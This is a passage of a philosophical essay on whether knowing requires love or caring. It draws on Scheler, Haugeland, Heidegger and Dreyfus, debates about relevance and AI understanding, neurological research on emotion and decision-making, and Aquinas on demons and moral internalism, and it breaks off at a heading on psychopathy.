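Zhok defends Scheler's claim that all knowledge begins in love without appealing to theology. To perceive anything, we have to distinguish it from other things, and every distinction expresses a preference for some differences over others. For example, an explosion's effects go on indefinitely, so physics alone does not determine where it ends. We stop calling it an explosion when it no longer matters to us as one. Even with a microscope, we choose where to look. Zhok concludes that if we count all preferential attitudes as love, love permeates all knowledge.

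The view that all knowledge begins in love is plausible here only if preference counts as love. The man who picks his late father's letter out of a pile of bills has shown a preference, because handwriting catches his eye and print does not. But Scheler himself tried to keep love separate from preference, as Zhok acknowledges, and people who hear that all knowing is loving don't expect it to mean only that some things catch our eye. If love means more than this, the letter is again a counterexample. In an introduction to Rousselot's essays that Marquette University quotes, Pol Vandevelde also says that Rousselot uses "love" both for the knower's disposition and for the relationship between knower and known. Such a relationship might hold even when the knower feels and wants nothing.

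Defenders can reply that the weak and strong senses of "love" differ only in degree. Scheler treats interest as the lowest degree of love, and lukewarm tea contains some heat, although nobody would call it hot. But interest can also grow into hatred. A man who loathes his former business partner may follow every detail of the partner's life. Scheler counts both love and hate among the basic acts through which we become aware of value. He could add that people hate only what threatens something they love. But the man would then love his money or his pride, and he would still know a great deal about a person he does not love.

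Balthasar and Weil have a better reply, that receptivity is demanding. It is hard to wait for the right answer or to let someone turn out better than we had decided she was. M had to admit that she might be a snob, and it seems reasonable to call what she achieved a form of love. But a clerk who looks up a tax rate only has to read what is on the page, so if his reading is a form of love, it is one that doesn't require him to overcome anything.

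## The argument that understanding requires caring

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue, without relying on theology, that understanding anything requires caring. Caring here means having a stake in how things turn out. The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) made this point in a 1979 essay on language, which Lemelin (2025) quotes in *Haugeland's understanding*: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

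### Haugeland's embarrassed friend

Haugeland was writing about programs that followed explicit rules and could barely process ordinary sentences. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on his essay, gives several of his examples, including "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." To see that "it" means the raincoat, a reader has to know that people hang up wet coats where they can drip. The next sentence might depend on a different piece of common sense, and nobody can predict which.

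Haugeland illustrates the role of caring with a story about a friend who kept a white rat. The rat usually followed her around campus, but one day a dog frightened it and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thinks a translator can choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing, which requires a sense of oneself as something that can be awkwardly compromised.

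This has not held up as a prediction about what computers could do. Lemelin accepts that today's language models meet the challenges Haugeland set, but argues that they still do not understand. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* finds two gaps in Haugeland's reasoning. Someone might understand this kind of personal involvement without reproducing the processes behind it, and a system might simulate it without having it. For example, a man who has never cared what others think of him could become an excellent translator of comic stories by studying what embarrasses other people.

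He still wouldn't know what embarrassment feels like. But this supports only a version of the domain claim, one about embarrassment, guilt and similar things. The story of the rat gives no reason to think a person needs a sense of self to understand why ice floats.

Lemelin argues for a more general conclusion, that caring makes understanding possible. Lemelin calls this view "transformative" and contrasts it with "additive" views, on which a machine would come to understand once engineers gave it enough data or the right extra component. On the transformative view, engineers could not add caring at the end. This is the secular view closest to the constitutive claim, and it is based on Heidegger.

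### Care in Heidegger, Dreyfus and Smith

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger uses "care" (*Sorge*) for the basic structure of human existence. A person, unlike a stone, faces the question of how to live, even if she never puts it into words, and this question shapes how she encounters things. A carpenter ordinarily encounters a hammer as something to drive nails with, and may think about its weight only when it is too heavy for the job. Klun (2024), in *Kaj pomeni misliti?*, explains that for Heidegger understanding, mood and speech always occur together, and that understanding is a way of living rather than an ability added to a life.

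For Heidegger, to care is to live out some answer to the question of how to live, whether or not one feels affection. A man who neglects his children and a man who dotes on them both care in this sense. So even if all understanding depends on care, it doesn't follow that it depends on love.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) turned these ideas against early AI research. He argued that researchers wrongly assumed that the world consists of separate facts and that people could write down all knowledge as rules. In practice, he said, our bodies and needs make some facts stand out. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he suggests that detached, logical thinking may derive from more involved abilities and need them to guide it. He pointed out that computers excelled at logic but struggled with pattern recognition, which we share with animals. Machines have since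 become good at recognising patterns without having needs, so this evidence no longer supports his argument. He may still be right about where human reasoning comes from, but other kinds of reasoning could have a different origin.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith separates reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself. Suppose a council's records list a flat as vacant. A clerk is reckoning when she correctly adds it to the total of vacant flats. On her way home she sees washing on its balcony, realises someone lives there, and is bothered that the record is wrong. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, report Smith's view that genuine care involves taking responsibility for our partial descriptions of the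 world and "going to bat" for them, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. The clerk, for example, might have to argue with her manager to get the record corrected.

A program could also catch the mistake by comparing the records with electricity bills. Smith's point must therefore be about why the mistake matters to the clerk, not just whether she finds it.

### The frame problem

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the best-known reason for thinking that computers cannot tell what matters. Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of soup from the stove to the table. Its program describes the kitchen with 200 facts and allows ten actions. The statement that the robot has moved the pan does not logically imply that the wall is still yellow or the window still shut. A programmer who spelled out the effect of every action on every fact would need 10 × 200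 = 2,000 statements, nearly all of them for facts that the action leaves unchanged.

Researchers largely solved this version of the problem with general rules under which a fact stays true unless an action changes it. But the robot still has to work out what its action will change. The soup moves with the pan, and so does a tea towel caught under the handle, whose corner will trail across a lit burner. Neither the towel nor the burner is dangerous alone, so the robot has to consider facts in combination. Two hundred facts make 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three, and most of these are useless, such as the colour of the wall paired with the day of the week. A person notices the towel without searching through these combinations.

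The programmer could tell the robot to check only combinations that are relevant to safety, but the robot would then need a way to find them. If it finds them by another search, that search needs limits too. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this regress has no end. They think rules of thumb don't avoid it, because the robot must first recognise that a particular rule suits its situation.

### The relevance argument

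Jaeger and colleagues explain the regress by a contrast between small and large worlds, which they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already fixed what the pieces are and how they can move. Living things have to cope with a large world, where problems arrive vague and nobody has listed the options. Before an organism can calculate anything, it has to turn its situation into a definite problem, which the authors call "relevance realization". They argue that no algorithm can do this. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

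1. Any situation has indefinitely many features.
2. To know anything about it, a knower must pick out the features that matter.
3. Features matter only relative to a stake.
4. Only a being that must keep itself going has a stake of its own.
5. An algorithm does not have to keep itself going.
6. So an algorithm has only borrowed relevance: what it picks out matters to someone else.

The first step is hard to deny. The soup has many properties, including its temperature, its price and its distance from the moon. But no knower has to sort through them all, because eyes and ears respond to very few of them. Jaeger and colleagues ask how a limited being came to have these particular senses. A person's senses come mostly from evolution, and a robot can see because an engineer fitted a camera. Most of the selection therefore happens before the person or robot looks at the soup.

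The second step is also true, but it counts against machines only if they cannot pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues seem to think they cannot, since they call it a "pipe dream" that purely algorithmic systems could think and act like human beings. But systems that learn from examples now select relevant features well, without being given a rule for each case. Chen and colleagues write that image recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes.

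Jaeger and colleagues could reply that training has implicitly "precoded" the solution. By that standard, evolution has also precoded the behaviour of their own example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar because countless generations of trial and error have given it the right mechanism. They count the bacterium as realizing relevance, even though they say it intends nothing and is aware of nothing.

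They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a sufficiently rich and consistent system of formal arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They argue that, similarly, no formal description can capture relevance completely. That may be so, but they also say that some part of the world escapes every limited being, including people, so this limit would not set machines apart. A machine also does not have to reproduce a living process to do the same job. For example, an autopilot can navigate to Iceland without reproducing everything about how a goose does it.

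So the argument has to shift from whether a machine can find what matters to whether anything matters to the machine. Cases of people whose brain injuries have dulled their feelings provide some evidence about whether caring helps humans pick out what matters, but they cannot show that every possible knower must care in order to do so.

The third step is plausible. Loose gravel on a road matters to a cyclist and not to a pilot flying over it. But a person can judge relevance by someone else's stake. A solicitor reads a forty-page lease for a tenant who wants to keep a dog, and picks out the two clauses that bear on this. She dislikes dogs and doesn't care whether the tenant succeeds. She wants her fee, but the clauses are relevant because of what the tenant wants. She understands the lease perfectly well without sharing the tenant's stake.

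This shows that the argument is missing a premise, since an algorithm that has only borrowed relevance might still understand. A defender could reply that the solicitor understands what the dog means to the tenant because other things matter to her. That reply is fair, and close to Haugeland's point about embarrassment, but it explains only how she understands the tenant. It is less clear that anything has to matter to her for her to understand the lease.

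### Whether a stake requires a life to lose

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Jaeger and colleagues support with an account of how a living cell differs from other things. A cell's enzymes help to make its other parts, including its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials that the enzymes need. Each part depends on others that the cell itself produces. If a cell stops maintaining itself for good, it dies and soon is no longer a cell, whereas a chess program that stops winning is still a chess program. The cell's goal of maintaining itself is therefore its own in a strong sense, whatever process gave it that goal.

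Jaeger and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program gets a numerical score for what it does and adjusts itself to score higher. They regard the engineers' term for these scores, "rewards", as a metaphor because someone outside the program sets the target. They think true motivation can come only from being fragile and mortal, because a system that cannot perish or suffer damage "has no reason to act".

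This is a good account of one way to own a goal, but people also care about many things that have nothing to do with survival. A retired postman may spend his evenings trying to work out where a medieval bridge stood. He has to be alive to do this, but his need to stay alive doesn't explain why the bridge matters to him. Some people give up their lives for something they care about more. Jaeger and colleagues admit in a note that the connection between staying alive and other kinds of norm is "not fully developed or understood".

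Keeping oneself going is also probably not enough for caring. Sugar is good for a bacterium much as rain is good for a fern. If that counts as mattering, it is close to what Aquinas called natural appetite, which a thing can have without knowing anything.

Aquinas would reject the fourth step for another reason. In the secular argument, caring depends on need, but Aquinas believed that God, who cannot perish and needs nothing, loves most perfectly. A Christian who uses the secular argument to show that machines cannot know would have to explain why it does not apply to God.

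### Machines that keep themselves going

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have something to lose, and so might have a stake in what happens to them. They noted that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Living bodies keep conditions such as temperature within the limits that life requires, a process called homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers the state of its body. The proposed robots would be made of soft materials with sensors throughout, and would have to look after their own condition. Man and Damasio thought such machines might have an equivalent of feeling, and might come to care about what they do.

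In 2022 Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven, tried a much simpler version in software. They built a network that classifies pictures, such as handwritten digits, and designed it so that the digits it processed could raise or lower its learning rate. Recognising them correctly therefore helped it stay in working order. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the labels changed fastest.

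The experiment shows that vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but not that anything matters to the system. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly say that the network imitates having something at stake, since it did not make its own parts and the programmers decided which digits would affect it and how.

People who argue that understanding requires caring would find it much harder to dismiss a robot that found its own energy, made its own spare parts and would fall apart permanently if it stopped. They could not rule it out just because people had designed it, since a child's hunger is her own even if her parents decided to have her.

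One of Jaeger and colleagues' replies to a critic helps the engineer. The biologist Robert Rosen had argued that no computation could fully capture a self-producing system, but Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that they could simulate Rosen's model in a standard formal language for computation. Jaeger and colleagues answer that a calculation that refers back to itself differs from a body that builds itself out of matter. That seems right, but it makes the difference one of physical construction, and they give no strong reason why only cells could be built that way. Their argument works best against a program that runs on computers people power and repair.

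Even then, Haugeland would probably have asked for more than a fear of breaking down. Lemelin connects "giving a damn" with Haugeland's later work on Heidegger's account of death, in which caring includes taking responsibility. A robot could back away from water to protect its circuits without taking responsibility for anything. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine, also drawing on Haugeland, criticizes people for handing grave responsibilities to algorithms that are incapable of taking responsibility.

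### A stake is not yet love

A hungry dog searching a kitchen has a stake in what it finds. It picks out the smell of the bin and ignores the yellow wall, so it meets every condition in the relevance argument. But it doesn't love truth, because it would be just as satisfied if a mistaken belief led it to the meat. Aquinas would say that the dog has an appetite for what it senses but lacks a will, which it would need to love truth as a good.

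*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals could not do things like mathematics, while many now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions that animals have. Someone who thinks that all knowing involves love of the truth has to require more of a machine than an animal's emotions. In their introduction to *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence*, Hooke, McGrath and colleagues (2023) hold that human intelligence includes "an intention toward truth", and that a machine would need something like it before anyone could call it more than artificially intelligent.

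Having a stake in something can also make a person understand it less well. In *Loving and knowing* (2019), De Jaegher retells a story by the philosopher Kym Maclaren about a horse trainer who sees his horse only as a way to make money. He trains it constantly and ignores its need to roam and play. The horse grows sullen and eventually breaks down. The trainer has a large stake in the horse, but he knows it badly because that stake determines which of its features he notices.

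He lacks what Maclaren calls "letting be", which means engaging closely with the horse without forcing it to fit what he wants from it. De Jaegher, who studies how people make sense of things together, thinks we know this balance best from loving relationships, in which each person has to stay close to the other without taking the other over. Her account resembles Balthasar's view that a knower must be ready for a thing to differ from what the knower expected, but it doesn't depend on his theology.

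De Jaegher concludes that loving and knowing "entail each other", which is as strong as the constitutive claim. She applies this even to things we hate. To get rid of a disease, she says, researchers have to study it in depth and open themselves to it, whereas people who hate something decide too much about it in advance. Augustine's answer was that we can love knowing about a vice without loving the vice. De Jaegher instead finds the love in how we approach the thing itself. But a researcher who hates malaria because it killed her brother can still accept whatever her results show. She can let the parasite be what it is while she studies it, even though she wants to eradicate it. This is clearly good research, but it seems odd to call her approach to the parasite love.

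De Jaegher has stronger evidence about knowing people. Psychologists test the emotional abilities of patients with dementia by asking them to sort photographs of faces into categories such as happy, sad and angry. Patients get worse at this, and families hear that the patient is losing the capacity for emotion. Yet someone who sits with the patient on a park bench can often see which carers he is at ease with, and how this changes from day to day. People learn things in each other's company that the test misses, but an attentive nurse who did not love the patient might learn many of them too.

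She does not deny that detached knowledge exists, but she calls it an abstraction from the engagement in which all human knowing begins. This supports a version of the starting claim but undermines the stronger one. A psychologist who records that a patient correctly sorted eleven of twenty faces knows something about him. She may have learned to count on her mother's lap, but her mother's love is not part of that knowledge.

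## What brain injury and experiments show about feeling and knowing

The arguments so far have relied mostly on imagined cases and everyday experience. Neurologists have also studied people who lost some of their feelings through brain injury, and psychologists have run experiments on curiosity. Their results could support three conclusions. The weakest is that feeling helps people know things, as good light helps them read. A stronger one is that people cannot know some things without feeling, which is close to the domain claim. The strongest is that all knowing contains feeling, which is the constitutive claim if feeling counts as love.

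### Patients who knew which cards were bad

A brain tumour left a patient known as E.V.R. with damage to the part of both frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that he could no longer plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Yet he did well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as other people's. But he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

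Antonio Damasio suspected that this difficulty explained the bad decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), thinking of an option sets off a bodily reaction, or the brain's prediction of one, which marks the option as promising or dangerous. A person can then drop most options immediately and think carefully about the few that remain. If Damasio is right, feeling does some of the selecting that, according to the relevance argument, every knower must do.

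His group invented a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to measure the problem. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a version in which a player gets $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, revealed only after the player turns the card over. Ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a loss of $250. Ten from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250, a gain of $250.

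The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured the $100 decks for a while, and then moved to the $50 decks. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain did just as well, although several had poor memories. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to the $100 decks. E.V.R. played three more times, the last six months later, and did not improve.

Earlier tests suggested that the patients could imagine options and their outcomes as well as anyone, so to Bechara and colleagues the defect seemed to lie in acting on knowledge rather than in lacking it. The patients resemble Bourget's smoker, who knew all the facts about smoking for years before she quit. Someone who holds the completion claim could say that the patients' knowledge was real but unfinished, because it did not move them.

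A later experiment by the same group, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), dealt more directly with knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played while the researchers measured how much they sweated and regularly stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say which decks were risky, they began to choose the better ones and to sweat more when about to draw from the risky ones. Three of the healthy players never fully worked out the game but played well anyway, while three of the patients worked it out and still played badly. None of the patients began to sweat more before risky draws.

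The healthy players' results look like an experimental version of Scheler's trumpet call, in which we sense a thing's value before we perceive what the thing is. They suggest that feeling can help people gain knowledge. But the three patients who worked out the game knew which decks were bad without the feeling that shows up as sweat. This is evidence against the constitutive claim, at least if the claim is about that kind of feeling.

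### What the healthy players knew

The evidence that the body reacts before the mind knows depends on how carefully the researchers asked players what they knew. In the 1997 experiment, the researchers asked players to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player with only a tentative idea might not have mentioned it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave the game to forty students. Twenty answered the original open questions, and they again seemed to choose well while they had only a hunch. The other twenty answered much more specific questions. They rated each deck, estimated how much it paid, how often it charged a penalty and how large the penalties were, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. These estimates implied how much a player should expect to gain or lose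 per card. For example, a player who thought a deck paid $100 a card and charged $1,250 on one card in ten should expect to lose $25 a card, since 100 − 1,250/10 = −25.

Every time the experimenters stopped the game, most of the students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. The students' answers were better than their play, perhaps because some were still trying other decks or enjoyed taking risks.

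This removes the main reason for thinking that the bodily reactions came first, though Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it doesn't prove the reactions had no influence. A player who already suspects a deck may sweat as she reaches for it because of her suspicion. It is also unclear whether sweating marks a deck as bad. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the better decks had the larger swings between winning and losing, players sweated more before choosing those decks, which they clearly preferred.

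Another possible explanation for the patients' poor play, suggested by Maia and McClelland, is that they found it hard to give up a choice that had once paid. One of the $100 decks pays out nine times in a row before its first penalty, of $1,250, so a player has good reason to like it at first. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. In a simpler test by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to a nearby area could say that the rule had changed but kept following the old one.

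Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their theory concerns emotional signals, whether or not a person consciously knows anything about the decks, and that the signal to give up an old choice may itself be emotional. They also stressed that knowing enough does not guarantee a good decision. This may well rescue the theory as an account of why people act on what they know, but it does not help show that the knowledge itself contains feeling. They also mentioned that, in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

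Later reviews have not made the card game stronger evidence about knowing. Dunn and colleagues list two studies in which 31% and 37% of the healthy volunteers scored in the same range as the patients, and conclude that the theory needs more support. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and playing well. Differences in sweating therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in scores, and the correlation does not show which causes which. A more recent review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still presents the theory as one in which emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge. That remains possible, but the game gives little reason to think people need the emotion to learn which decks are bad.

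### Familiar faces

People with the Capgras delusion believe that someone they know, usually a partner or close relative, has been replaced by an impostor who looks exactly the same. The delusion can follow brain damage or accompany psychiatric illness.

Some people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have nearly the opposite problem. They cannot identify the faces of people they know well, but their skin responds more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers'. To explain this, Bauer proposed that the brain processes faces by two routes, one that leads to conscious identification and one that produces an emotional response. *Levels and kinds of explanation* describes how Ellis and Young then applied this idea to Capgras. In their view, the patient can still identify the face but has lost the emotional response to it. His wife looks right but doesn't feel familiar, and he explains this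 by supposing that she is someone else. According to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, Ellis and colleagues later confirmed their prediction.

Identifying a face and responding to it probably depend on partly separate processes, because each can be lost while the other remains. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. Face blindness alone would be weaker evidence, since a single process could produce both results, with damage spoiling identification first because it is the harder task. But Capgras patients lose the response and keep the seemingly harder ability to identify faces.

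Identifying a face does not seem to include an emotional response to it, or the other way round. Face blindness is a problem for Gregory the Great's saying that love itself is knowledge, at least if a skin response can show love, because a woman with this condition might have that response to her brother's photograph without knowing it is him.

A defender of the domain claim can draw a stronger conclusion from Capgras. The husband sees every feature correctly, yet he is wrong about the most important thing, whether she is his wife. He seems to need the missing response to know who she is. This is probably the best neurological evidence that some knowledge needs feeling, and it concerns persons, the example the claim's defenders favour.

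But the missing response cannot be the whole explanation. A man numb with grief may feel nothing when his wife comes into the room, yet he does not conclude that a stranger has replaced her. He remembers that she went out to buy milk, and he sees that she has brought it back. Many researchers therefore think that Capgras patients also have trouble evaluating strange ideas. If so, a person with sound judgment can know who his wife is without the feeling, though the feeling usually makes it effortless.

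It is also doubtful that the missing response is love. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* explains that healthy people respond more strongly to the faces of those they love than to other well-known faces. But they also respond more strongly to famous faces than to strangers' faces, and there are anecdotal reports that having seen a face once before can be enough to produce a stronger response. The response may mostly be a sign of familiarity, which people can also feel towards someone they dislike.

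The evidence is also thin, because Capgras is rare and most reports describe a single patient. The reports best support the claim that a sense of familiarity helps people recognise one another.

### Curiosity and memory

Curiosity is a desire to find something out, so experiments on it bear on the starting claim. In 2014 Gruber and colleagues gave people trivia questions and showed them photographs of unrelated faces while they waited for the answers. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that participants later remembered more of the answers they had been curious about, and more of the faces they had seen while curious.

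Curiosity can have a large effect on how well people remember answers. *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 23 participants saw only questions whose answers they did not know. They later recalled 63% of the answers they had been more curious about and 40% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how likely participants had thought they were to know each answer.

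Attention may be part of the explanation. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* mentions an eye-tracking study in which curious people looked at where the answer would appear before it was shown. Augustine described the opposite experience, in which he often had to reread a page because his will had been on something else. Dopamine, a chemical messenger connected with reward, may also be involved, since activity in brain areas that use it predicts the improvement in memory.

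These results extend the starting claim, since desire helps people remember an answer as well as look for it. Yet people still remembered two-fifths of the answers that interested them less. A defender of the claim can fairly say that nobody in the experiment was completely indifferent, and that a little curiosity is still curiosity. Even so, the experiment measures how much curiosity helps, so it does not show that people need it to remember an answer.

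The finding about faces is harder to reconcile with the view that we know things by loving them. A person who badly wants to know which country has the most volcanoes is more likely to remember a stranger's face that appeared while she was waiting for the answer. She did not want to see the face, and there is no reason to think she loved it. If curiosity helps memory here, it does so as a general state of the brain, not as an attraction to the particular thing remembered.

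Researchers have since found limits to this effect. In two experiments, Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, found that curiosity improved memory for faces only if they appeared soon after the question. They think the benefit comes from the arousal of curiosity, not from waiting for the answer or getting it. Augustine says the love that follows an answer holds it in the mind, whereas in these experiments the initial wanting helped people remember, at least for the faces.

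Padulo, Marascia and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory*, found that curiosity improved memory for both answers and unrelated faces in younger and older adults, whether the faces were positive, negative or neutral. But *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* reports that curiosity about one thing made people remember unrelated school facts less well.

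### When inquiry stops

Some illnesses and injuries take away much of a person's curiosity. *Gray Matter Volume Changes in the Apathetic Elderly* defines clinical apathy as a lack of motivation that does not come from cognitive impairment, emotional distress or a disturbance of consciousness. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes a severe form in which patients may stay in the same place all day without speaking or starting anything, and their emotional responses are weak and brief.

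Apathy can follow damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one patient with a very rare pattern of damage, limited to this region on both sides of the brain. Eye-movement tests showed that the patient was insensitive to reward and that dopamine treatment reversed this.

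Suppose a man with severe apathy sits by a window all day. Several police cars pull up across the street, and he does not wonder why. When his daughter asks how many there are, he looks out and says four. Neurologists have described patients like him who can still reason when someone prompts them. His case supports the starting claim, because he learns almost nothing by himself and what he learns depends on his daughter's curiosity. It is less favourable to the constitutive claim, because he knows there are four cars as well as she would if she looked.

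However, apathy and loss of ability often occur together. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that about 40% of people with the disease have apathy, which researchers have linked to cognitive impairment. A patient who has stopped reading the newspaper may have lost interest in it, may find it harder to follow, or both. Although the definition of apathy distinguishes loss of interest from loss of ability, doctors cannot always tell which a patient has.

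### Why an injury cannot show that knowing contains love

If neurologists found that everyone who lost all feeling also lost all knowledge, that would show that human knowing depends on feeling, but not that feeling is part of knowing. Human knowing also depends on a beating heart, but a woman's heartbeat is not part of her knowledge that Paris is in France.

Aquinas reasoned in a similar way about injuries in the *Summa*. He observes that damage to a bodily organ can prevent a man from understanding even things he already knew, and concludes that the intellect needs images from the imagination, which works through an organ. He still denies that understanding is itself the act of any organ.

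A single person who knew something and felt nothing would refute the constitutive claim, but researchers have not found such a person. The patients in the gambling experiments sweated after they won or lost money, though not before. People with severe apathy also still have some emotional response, so a defender of the claim can always say that enough feeling was left.

The love in the constitutive claim also need not be a bodily emotion, since for Aquinas it can be a calm act of the will. Sweating is at best a sign of passion, and it isn't a reliable sign of love, since fear makes people sweat too. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that bodily responses play an important part in producing emotions. E.V.R. may have wanted to win as much as anyone, and a person who quietly accepts a truth as good might show no response that an electrode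 could detect.

Severe apathy looks more like an injury to the will, because the patient hardly begins anything. But Aquinas thinks the will, like the intellect, has no bodily organ. He could say that the injury prevents anything from appearing worth doing, so the will has nothing to respond to.

This reply protects the constitutive claim from the neurologists' evidence, but defenders who rely on it can't also use that evidence to support the claim. Anyone who cites Damasio's patients to show that all knowing is loving has to count the patients' missing bodily reactions as missing love, and then has to explain how three of the six patients in the 1997 experiment worked out which decks were bad.

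## Whether a mind can know well and love badly

Brain injuries can weaken feeling while leaving knowledge intact, but a clever mind that loves the wrong things is a harder case for anyone who ties knowing to loving. Aquinas believed that demons are such minds. In Christian teaching, demons are angels who turned against God. They have no bodies, so neither a damaged organ nor a bodily passion can explain what they do.

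### What the demons kept

In CCEL's *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*, another article of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that demons kept all their natural knowledge when they fell. His reason is that an angel is simply a mind, with no part that God could take away as a punishment, as a man can lose a hand. Angels can also have knowledge that God gives by grace. Some of it is "purely speculative", such as a divine secret, and demons have less of this than good angels because God reveals to them only what is necessary. The rest "produces love for God" and belongs to the gift of wisdom. Demons have none of this, just as they have no charity.

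The demons still know a great deal. By nature they know God better than any human being can by nature, and they learn from long experience and from the good angels. Aquinas admits one serious gap, which is that they did not fully know who Christ was. If they had, they would never have brought about his crucifixion. He says they didn't know because God had shown them so little. A defender of the domain claim could add that God showed them less because they had turned away from him.

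Aquinas also takes from Augustine the idea that good angels have "evening" knowledge of created things, which they refer to the Creator's praise. Demons know created things without referring them to God, and Aquinas calls their knowledge "nocturnal". This fits the completion claim, since the knowledge is real but lacks something it should have. In a CCEL article on whether demons enlighten one another, he similarly argues that one demon can tell another what it thinks but does not enlighten it, because enlightening it would mean directing it to God.

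Anyone who accepts Aquinas's account of demons must reject "knowing is loving" if it means that whoever knows also loves rightly. They can still accept the weaker claim that every knower loves something. In *On the Wickedness of Demons*, a set of extracts from the *Summa*, Aquinas says that demons attack people out of envy and imitate divine power out of arrogance. Envy and arrogance both involve wanting something. *The Punishment Of The Demons*, the full question that contains the article on their knowledge, also covers their obstinacy. A human being can reconsider a choice and reverse it, but Aquinas holds that an angel never does.

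The weaker claim follows from his principle that every intellect comes with a will. But a demon that understands how the planets move may love only its own excellence.

Aquinas explains how anyone could know so much and choose so badly in the question just before (part 1, question 63), where he distinguishes two ways of sinning. One is to choose something evil, such as adultery, which a man can do only through some ignorance or error, because he has to see it as good. The other is to choose something that really is good while disregarding the rule that should govern it, as when a man prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down. This requires no ignorance, only a failure to consider what he ought to consider. Aquinas says that the angels sinned in this second way, by seeking their own good without submitting to God's will.

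### Does judging something good already move us?

Modern philosophers have a similar dispute about ordinary people. Moral internalism is the view that judging an act good or right already involves some motivation to do it. It resembles the premise missing from New Polity's argument, that whoever grasps a thing as good loves it. The usual opponent of internalism is the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) summarises his view as being that beliefs, even about what is good, cannot motivate action without a desire.

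In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith explains that three attractive claims are hard to accept together: moral judgments are beliefs, they motivate by themselves, and no belief motivates without a separate desire. Someone who accepts Hume's view of motivation can still be an internalist by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. On that view, calling cruelty wrong partly expresses an attitude against it, and the motivation comes with that attitude.

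Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motives usually change when their moral judgments do. Suppose a friend persuades a man that eating veal is wrong. The next time the man sees it on a menu, he will probably feel some reluctance. Hume's followers can say that the man already wanted to do the right thing and has just learned what it is. Smith finds this explanation unattractive, because a good person cares directly about the calves, or about his wife and children, and not only about doing whatever turns out to be right.

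This is an appealing picture of a good person, but internalism has to be true of bad and exhausted people too. A woman with severe depression may judge that she ought to visit her uncle in hospital and feel no motivation to go. Many internalists, including Smith, therefore say only that a moral judgment motivates a person insofar as she is rational. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it allows a person to judge correctly without being motivated, which the missing premise rules out.

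The other difficult case is the amoralist, who knows what is wrong and doesn't care. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person may use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. If so, he knows a fact about society but makes no moral judgment of his own. Internalism is hard to test because researchers have to find out which kind of judgment someone is making.

### Psychopathy

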